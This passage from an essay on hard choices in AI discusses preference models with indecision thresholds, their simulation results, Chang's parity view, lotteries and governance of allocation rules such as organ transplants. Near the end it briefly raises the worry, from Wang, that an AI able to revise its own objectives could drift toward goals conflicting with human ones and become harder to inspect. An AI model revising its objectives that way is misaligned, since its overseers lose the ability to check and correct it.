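Even with the right range of weights, Wang's ensemble cannot identify a close call. Like the set-of-weights model, it wrongly flags choices between near-copies as hard, such as the choice between rule A and the near-copy that scores 9.9 and 4.1. It would treat two organ rules as equal only if they had identical scores on lives and fairness.

Flanigan and Si distinguish these cases by keeping the evidence for each option separate. In their model, a person has several priorities, each with a weight. For every pair, we add up the weighted evidence for one option and do the same for the other. The sum of the two amounts measures how much is at stake, and the difference between them measures how clear the choice is. There are two thresholds:

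- If the sum is below the first threshold, the person is indifferent.
- If the sum is above it, but the difference is too small a share of the sum, she is in conflict.

Otherwise, she prefers the option with more evidence.

Suppose the weight on lives is 0.55, the first threshold is 0.2 points, and a clear preference requires a difference of at least a quarter of the sum.

| Pair | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | Sum | Difference | Result |
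|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.200 | 2.250 | 4.450 | 0.050 | Conflict |
| A+ and B | 2.475 | 2.250 | 4.725 | 0.225 | Conflict |
| A+ and A | 0.275 | 0 | 0.275 | 0.275 | A+ preferred |
| A and its near-copy | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.100 | 0.010 | Indifference |

The second threshold serves the same purpose as Wang's ensemble. As we saw with randomly drawn pairs, if each weight can be up to a quarter higher or lower, an option needs a lead of more than a quarter of the total to win at every admissible weighting. For the organ rules, this means weights on lives from about 0.42 to 0.67. The first threshold adds a way to recognise when hardly anything is at stake, which the ensemble lacks.

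However, that threshold would mislabel some hard choices as ties. Choosing between two very different desserts can be hard even though little is at stake, and a system that looks only at the stakes would call it a tie. A small improvement to one option would distinguish such a choice from a tie, if the improvement is large enough for the person to notice.

Flanigan and Si prove that their model reduces to Bradley-Terry and similar models when both thresholds are zero and every priority can judge each pair on its own. With zero thresholds, conflict and indifference never occur. The person always leans one way, and if the difference is small, she picks each option about half the time. Forcing a choice is harmless under these assumptions because the person is never undecided.

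### What forced answers cost

Flanigan and Si simulated what happens when the thresholds aren't zero. In each case, a decision rule must select one of five candidates, such as patients waiting for a kidney. Each candidate has random scores on five features, and the simulated person gives each feature a weight. A learning program is given the features and estimates the weights by asking the person about pairs of candidates, choosing the questions it predicts will be most informative. The researchers repeated every test with 40 different sets of true weights.

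In the first group of tests, both thresholds were 0.25 on the researchers' scale, and the program assumed a Bradley-Terry model. The person always had to pick someone, so when she was in conflict or indifferent, she used one of three habits. The table shows how much the learned rule then lost, as a share of the available range between good and bad choices.

| What the person does when undecided | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
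|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Lets her most important decisive priority settle it | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The errors in the learned weights were more noticeable, at 14–24% of the largest possible error, and they reflected the person's habits. When she chose by her most important decisive priority, the program gave too much weight to her top priority in 38 of 40 runs. When she favoured people like herself, the learned weights usually shifted towards her own features. Anyone who reads those weights as a statement of her values will be misled, even though the rule makes good choices in most cases.

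Some of this may not be a real loss. The simulations measure loss against the rule that maximises the weighted sum of the person's priorities, and Flanigan and Si don't claim that she most prefers that rule. If she is really torn between two candidates, choosing the one with a slightly lower sum may not be a mistake. But the largest losses are too big to dismiss this way, since a loss of 39% of the maximum range probably means the rule selected someone she would clearly reject.

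### What "I can't decide" reveals

In the second group of tests, the person could report her indecision. This usually sped up the learning, even though she answered fewer questions with a definite choice. With both thresholds at 0.4, the program reached a weight error below 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 2, after about 25 questions. After 100 questions, the results were as follows.

| How the program treats indecision | Weight error |
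|---|---|
| Learns from it | 0.014 |
| Forces a choice, which the person makes exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes | 0.16 |
| Discards the answer | 0.34 |

After 25 questions, the program that learned from indecision had an average loss of 0.03%, compared with 1.2% for forced choices and 1.8% for discarding undecided answers. Discarding did even worse at higher thresholds. At a threshold of 0.6, it left an error of 0.62 after 100 questions, compared with 0.012 when the program used the reports of indecision. Forced choices did better only when the person was undecided about nearly everything.

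The organ rules show why indecision is informative. Suppose we don't know how someone weighs lives against fairness. If she picks B over A, and we ignore random mistakes, we learn only that her weight on lives is below 5/9. If she says she is conflicted, and the conflict threshold is a quarter, her weight must be between about 0.43 and 0.68, a range less than half as wide as the first. The program could also learn the thresholds at the same time as the weights, with almost no loss of speed.

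It made almost no difference whether the person reported conflict and indifference separately or used one answer for both, so annotators filling in a questionnaire would not have to distinguish the two. Once the program has learned the weights and thresholds, it can infer which kind of indecision a pair is likely to produce.

The simulated people reported their indecision honestly and with only a little noise. Real people might claim to be undecided to avoid the effort of choosing, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. The gains may also be smaller if researchers ask random questions instead of choosing informative ones. The simulations show that reports of indecision can be very useful if people give them in good faith, but we need experiments with people to find out whether they do.

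Flanigan and Si's program also starts with a list of features. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder problem, in which a program is given the number of objectives but has to learn what they are. People compare two courses of action and may prefer either, call them equal or call them incomparable. In the paper's extension of the Bradley-Terry model, "incomparable" becomes more likely as the differences between the two options vary more from one objective to another.

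Drago and colleagues prove that, with suitable comparisons, two objectives can be recovered except for their labels and the scale of the conflict between them. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets generally fit the answers equally well, and more data cannot narrow down the possibilities. The result also depends on people calling options incomparable because their objectives conflict. Drago and colleagues note that missing information or an ambiguous question can produce the same answer, but set those cases aside.

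### Asking for the priorities themselves

People can also hesitate because a question leaves out something they need to know. Suppose two regions are waiting for organs, two equally good organs will arrive, and a member of the transplant authority wants each region to get one. If we ask her which region should get the first organ, she can't say, because it depends on who gets the second. This isn't a gap in her ranking, because when we describe the whole plan, she clearly prefers one organ for each region to two for either.

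Flanigan and Si call priorities like this "inseparable". They prove that when such a priority is perfectly balanced, no number of questions about single cases can reveal how much weight it has. In one example, someone cares a lot about equality and a little about her own family. Her answers about single cases reflect only her preference for her family, so the learned rule gives her family everything.

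They therefore propose asking people directly about their priorities. The person would first describe in her own words how a decision rule should and shouldn't behave. The system would translate each priority into a formula and use comparisons to learn the weights. It would also ask her to explain her answers. If her explanation revealed a priority she had left out, the system would add it and reinterpret her earlier answers accordingly. She could inspect and correct the resulting list.

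This would help the system flag hard choices, because it could name the conflicting priorities. A doctor or an official could then check whether the conflict is real or the system has misunderstood the question. Translating a stated priority into a precise one is difficult, though. "Treat the regions fairly" might mean equal waiting times, equal death rates or an equal share of organs, and the person may not know which she means. Flanigan and Si suggest tracking this uncertainty and asking further questions when it affects the decision, but they have not yet tested the method on people.

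### The Parity Model

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang sets a more demanding goal, which is for machines to recognise when options are on a par. She distinguishes parity from uncertainty, incomparability and indeterminacy. In her view, the relation between the options permits an arbitrary choice in those three cases, but never when the options are on a par.

Neither Wang's ensemble nor Flanigan and Si's thresholds could draw all of these distinctions. Since parity, incomparability and vagueness are consistent with the same totals, a system could at most flag the pair and apply whichever account its designers accept. Wang uses a broader category that includes all hard choices of this kind, and thinks picking arbitrarily is sometimes fine, for example between Lisbon and Barcelona.

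Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes lead a project at Oxford to put her ideas into practice. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes it as a one-year project with simplified "toy" models, supported by a British government grant for AI safety. The team also includes the logician Kit Fine. In the part on recruitment, a system programmed with an employer's criteria flags a hard choice between candidates instead of ranking them. The hiring committee then clarifies which values matter most, and its answer shapes both the decision and how the algorithm works afterwards. The team is also developing an app, based on language models, that would tell users whether a personal decision is a hard choice and take them through the values involved.

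The project does not appear to have published any results yet. In a February 2026 interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang said that AI systems need a "fundamental rewiring" to recognise parity. She compared them to systems built without the possibility of equality, which we would obviously want to fix. Wang's ensemble, which combines ordinary reward models under a new rule, suggests that the change could be less drastic. But the comparison with equality is also apt because a system with a third answer is useful only if it gives that answer in the right cases.

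Recruitment would be a good place to test this. If the system flags two candidates as a hard choice, a few extra weeks of experience for one of them should not remove the flag. The system should not flag two candidates with almost identical CVs. If it flags a pair only because it lacks information, the flag should disappear when it learns more about the candidates. The researchers would have to run these tests before the committee's answers change the algorithm. If the system adopts the committee's weights, it will flag fewer candidates over time, whether or not it has become better at recognising hard choices.

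## Who or what should decide when neither option is better?

Wang compares three policies for what a system should do after flagging two options as a hard choice. It can let a person choose, pick at random, or decide for itself by revising its own priorities.

Chang favours leaving the decision to a person. In a passage that Wang quotes, she writes that a machine facing a hard choice should "halt its processing and await human input". People already supervise many systems, for example to abort an attack that a weapon has chosen or to help a system learn what they want, but Chang wants human input for a different reason. If two options are on a par, the person has no error to catch and may have no preference for the system to learn. The person's job is instead to create a new reason for choosing one of them.

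### Commit or drift

Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarizes a talk Chang gave in February 2025. Chang said that when options are on a par, a person can commit to one of them or drift into it. For example, Tom, Dick and Harry might be on a par as partners for you. If you commit to Harry, you make him the best person for you to spend your life with. If you drift into a relationship with him, you still choose him intentionally, but he remains on a par with Tom and Dick.

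Chang's *Do We Have Normative Powers?* defines "normative powers" as capacities to create reasons by willing or say-so, and concedes that they seem mysterious. Promising is a familiar candidate, but on the usual account a promise only triggers an existing reason to do what one has promised. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang argues that a commitment to a partner can't work this way, and that the commitment itself is the source of the special reasons that come with it.

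Suppose a member of the transplant authority commits herself to saving lives. On Chang's view, she then has more reason to adopt rule A than rule B, though she didn't before. Broome could describe this as her making "better" more precise.

If we can create reasons at will, it is unclear why we could do so only when options are on a par. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022), point out that people also promise to do things they already had good reason to do, or good reason not to do. Chang's answer is that commitments may settle a choice only when the other reasons don't. Without a limit like this, a person could make a terrible choice right just by committing to it.

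A system that knew someone well might predict which option she would commit to. Chang thinks a prediction would not be enough, because the new reason exists only if the person actually commits. Cherwell's interviewer sums up Chang's view as saying that forcing a ranking on such options distorts our values, and that acting on the distortion at scale becomes misalignment. When he suggested that the damage would be limited to hard cases, Chang compared the situation to parents choosing for their child. They may pick a good career, spouse and city, but a child who follows all their advice becomes the person they wanted.

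Scale does make a difference. Of 1,000 people who use the same range of weights as the member of the authority, about 580 would pick the improved rule A+ over B. The model in the earlier training example ended up proposing A+ about 24 times as often as B, so if all 1,000 people asked it, it would tell about 960 of them to choose A+. None would get an option they had reason to reject, but most would get the same recommendation without learning that they could reasonably have chosen either option.

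That is a real drawback, although "misalignment" seems a strong word for it. A system could avoid much of it by recommending A+ and adding that B is also reasonable. Chang's theory also seems to allow a person to commit to an option after a system has picked it, as people sometimes commit to careers they drifted into. If so, the system needs to halt only when the choice would be hard to undo.

### Goodman's hard limit

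Goodman uses parity to argue for a stronger conclusion, that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices. His main example is a company that wants a hiring algorithm to be fair. He cites a survey that found more than twenty-one definitions of algorithmic fairness, and a proof by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that three attractive fairness conditions generally conflict.

For example, suppose half the applicants in one group and a fifth in another would do well in the job, and the algorithm can't tell members of the same group apart. Scores of 50% and 20% would be accurate for each group as a whole, but good applicants from the second group would get lower scores than equally good applicants from the first. Giving everyone the same score would remove this difference, but the scores would no longer be accurate.

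Goodman concludes that the definitions of fairness are on a par, so a person has to commit to one before a system can apply it. He argues that an AI able to resolve hard choices in general would have to be able to resolve those in its own design. He calls delegating such choices to AI impossible and "unconscionable". He also suspects that research on fair algorithms has had little effect because organisations are reluctant to commit to a definition when no law requires it.

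The conflict between definitions of fairness doesn't show that they are on a par. Organ rule F was the best of three rules even though rule A saved more lives and rule B was fairer, and one definition of fairness might likewise be best for hiring. The long dispute over fairness also doesn't show that any one person's ranking has a gap. Even if the definitions are on a par, a system could still pick one at random, though Goodman thinks it couldn't commit to that definition.

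Part of his argument is also out of date. In 2021 he wrote that a problem is suitable for AI only if we can state it mathematically. Developers still train language models with numerical objectives, but people now give those models tasks in ordinary words, including some that involve weighing values nobody has measured.

### No time to ask

Wang's main objection to asking a person is that it can be too slow. A self-driving car may face many hard choices about how to distribute risk among the people on the road. If it handed each one to the driver, there would be little point in having such a car, and the interruptions could cause accidents. Wang thinks the same is probably true of automated trading and some medical and military systems.

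Chang has a partial answer, because her claim that parity never permits an arbitrary choice concerns only how the options relate to each other, not extrinsic grounds such as saving time. A car with half a second to choose may therefore be allowed to pick arbitrarily. A harder test of her view will come from a project, led by Goodman, to build algorithms that recognise the hard choices senior military commanders face in war games and in the field. Oxford Faculty of Law describes the project as being in the early stages of development.

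When there are too many cases to discuss one by one, people can settle the hard choice in advance. For donated livers, the hard choice is how much to penalise distance. A committee can take months to decide this, rather than meeting each time a liver becomes available.

Laitinen and Sahlgren object that a commitment made in advance can create new hard cases. If designers program a robot to choose P over R whenever the two are on a par, it may still face a hard choice between P and a slightly improved R. The same can happen with the organ rules if the authority commits itself only to preferring A to B, which rules out weights on lives of 5/9 or less. An improved B that scores 6 on lives and 10 on fairness would beat A at weights below 0.6 and lose at weights above, so the authority would face a new hard case. Committing to one exact weight would prevent this, but the system would then flag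 no cases, even ones the authority had never considered.

### Can one person's commitment bind another?

Chang's favourite examples are choices about a person's own life. If you commit to being a philosopher, you may gain a new reason to be one. It is much less clear why an official's commitment to saving lives should give any reason to a patient who misses out on a liver because of it.

Laitinen and Sahlgren raise this problem for robot designers. Designers clearly have power over what a robot does, but that doesn't give them the authority to decide, just as building a faulty voting machine doesn't give someone the authority to decide an election. A robot's users have a better claim to decide for themselves, but when a self-driving car puts other people at risk, Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that those people should perhaps have a say too. According to MINT Research's *Paper in AI & Society*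 (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov similarly argue that current methods of aligning AI with human values, including training on human feedback, don't give morally controversial outputs political legitimacy.

Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, would settle such questions through the institutions around a system. Chang developed the idea of parity for a single person or authority, but they apply it to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power, which makes hard choices political. They want developers to consult those affected when deciding what the system is for, what information it uses, what it optimises and how it will operate. People must be able to dissent, and if they can't agree, not building the system should remain an option.

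Once a system is running, Dobbe and colleagues want people to be able to stop using it ("exit") and to propose changes that its managers will seriously consider ("voice"). A patient who needs a liver can hardly leave the national waiting list, so voice matters more there. Voice is also easier to exercise when someone has written the tradeoff down. Patients can object to the 10% weight that the lung policy gives to placement efficiency, but not easily to one hidden in a learned reward.

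This proposal partly addresses a different problem, because people can disagree even if none of them has a gap in their ranking. It is still a better answer than Chang's when a choice affects many people. A fair procedure can give the authority the right to adopt rule A without making A the better rule, and patients who lose out can accept the decision without sharing anyone's commitment. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, similarly treats alignment as a question of governance, about whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve this.

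### The case for a lottery

When two patients need the same kidney and neither has the stronger claim, a lottery gives them equal chances. It also prevents favouritism, and no one has to tell the loser that her life mattered less. The claims don't have to be exactly equal, since one extra month of expected survival may not make a patient's claim stronger. Wang adds that random picks are fast and use few resources.

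These reasons of fairness don't apply when a single patient must choose between two treatments, because she doesn't owe anyone else an equal chance. Wang and Chang both think that someone in the position of Sartre's student would be wrong to toss a coin. The student would lose the chance to decide what kind of person to be, which Wang thinks gives a deliberate choice a significance that a coin toss lacks. The gravity of the stakes can't be the only reason, since they are equally grave for the two kidney patients.

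Wang also argues that a random pick breaks the causal link between an agent's state of mind and its choice, and so partly releases the agent from accountability. Some people might welcome that, such as the participant who said she wouldn't sleep well after deciding who should get a kidney. But whoever sets up a lottery is still responsible for using it and for which options it includes. If the authority tossed a coin between A and B, it would still have to explain why it left out the compromise rule E.

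### When random picks add up badly

Picking at random between A and B is harmless in one respect, since neither is better, but a series of random picks can leave a system worse off. Suppose a system starts with A+, may swap it for B, and may then swap B for A. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with A when it could have kept the better A+, as in the short money pump described earlier. The table shows how often this happens with different methods of random picking, with any weights drawn uniformly from 0.4 to 0.7.

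| How the system picks | Ends with A+ | Ends with B | Ends with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin at each offer | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Draws a new weight at each offer | 58% | 22% | 20% |
| Draws one weight and keeps it | 58% | 42% | 0% |

A system that keeps one weight never ends up with A, because no single weight supports both swaps. A system could also avoid A by remembering which options it had turned down. But it may run as thousands of copies with no shared memory, and it is easier to give them all the same weight.

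Separate picks can lead to a bad outcome even if nobody reconsiders a decision. Suppose two regions must each decide whether to change their organ rules. The change would gain 4 points on lives in either region, but would lose 5 points on fairness in the north and 3 in the south. Both choices are gaps, because the change is better under some admissible weights but not under others. If each region tosses a coin, there is a one in four chance that only the north changes. The country then loses 5 points on fairness, when changing only the south would have brought the same gain on lives and lost only 3.

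No single weight would produce that result, but two officials with different commitments easily could. The result is therefore also a reason not to leave hard choices to whoever happens to be on duty.

Consistency can, however, be unfair to individual patients. If a fixed weight favours saving lives over fairness between regions, patients in remote areas may lose nearly every hard case, whereas a separate lottery for each case would give each of them a chance. The authority may have to choose between treating each patient fairly and getting the best overall combination of lives saved and fairness between regions.

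### Letting the system settle it

Wang says that an agent "resolves" a hard choice only if it comes to prefer one option through deliberation, without learning any new facts. A program that tosses a coin or falls back on a fixed weight picks an option without resolving the choice. He argues that even if AI agents learned to identify hard choices, they would still face the problem of resolving them (the "Resolution Problem"), because no known technology lets them revise their objectives as people revise their desires and priorities. Some systems modify their own reward models, but only within learning procedures that humans designed for human purposes.

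This claim of Wang's seems the most likely to become outdated. Some agents built on language models can already keep notes between tasks. One could write down that it will favour lives in hard cases, give its reasons, and follow the note from then on. From the outside, this would look a lot like a commitment. Wang could reply that people designed the training that led the agent to write the note, but people didn't design their own capacity to deliberate either. He also says that humans usually don't answer to any higher being when they revise their priorities, which is a point about authority more than ability.

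Laitinen and Sahlgren's argument is less dated because it doesn't depend on how capable machines are. They say that robots lack normative powers because a robot has no will to exercise and no personal autonomy for others to respect. A robot may do one thing instead of another, but its choice doesn't create a reason the way a person's promise does.

People can delegate authority, though, as when a lawyer signs a contract that binds a client. If the transplant authority agreed to stand by whatever weight a system chose between 0.4 and 0.7, that agreement would make the system's choice binding. Delegation probably wouldn't satisfy Chang, since for her a commitment means putting yourself behind an option. But that kind of personal commitment matters more for a marriage than for a public body that needs a defensible rule.

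Wang is not sure that we should want systems to resolve hard choices even if they could. A system that can revise its objectives may come to pursue goals that conflict with ours, and its decisions may become harder to interpret. It would need to revise its objectives only within limits, but he thinks those limits may be hard to set. In the organ example, anyone can check that the weight is still between 0.4 and 0.7, but there may be no such number to check if a system's priorities are spread across a neural network.

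Wang suggests that if we ever want to hold AI systems accountable for hard choices, the systems will have to resolve those choices instead of picking at random. He calls this a big "if" and leaves the overall question open. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that the solution might be simpler, and that perhaps a robot should treat both options as good enough and toss a coin.

### If there is a right answer after all

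Epistemicists would reject this debate's premise, since they think such choices are hard only because we don't know the right answer. On this view, a commitment can't replace the missing knowledge, and a system should defer to a person only if that person is more likely to know the answer than the system is. Dobbe and colleagues associate epistemicism with preference learning, since both assume that there is a definite answer to learn.

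The organ rules show how much the person's knowledge matters. Suppose exactly one weight is right, and all weights from 0.4 to 0.7 are equally likely. As we saw, a system that knows only this should adopt B, for an expected total of 7.35. Asking someone who knew the right weight would raise the expected total to about 7.66. Asking someone who answers with whichever weight comes to mind would lower it from 7.35 to about 7.33, even if asking took no time.

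A coin toss between A and B would also give an expected total of about 7.33, so the epistemicist loses little by using one. She loses more when one option is well ahead at most weights. For example, a rule that scores 13 on lives and 4 on fairness still forms a gap with B, but its expected total is 8.95, so tossing a coin between that rule and B would give 0.8 points less on average than choosing the rule.

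People often know their own lives best. Someone who has tasted two desserts, for example, knows things about her preferences that a system would have to guess. An allocation committee has no such advantage over a system with data on every past transplant. If nobody can know the right answer, as Schulz's version of epistemicism implies, the committee's knowledge is no reason to prefer its choice to a coin toss or to the system's best guess.

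But knowledge isn't the only reason to let people decide. A patient may refuse a treatment even if her doctor knows it would be best for her, and patients on a waiting list can demand a say whether or not one allocation rule is better. An epistemicist can therefore accept the institutions Dobbe and colleagues recommend and still reject Chang's account of commitment.

A system built on her assumption would consult people less as it became more confident in its estimate of the right weight. If she is wrong and there is no right weight, the system would eventually stop asking people about choices that have no correct answer.
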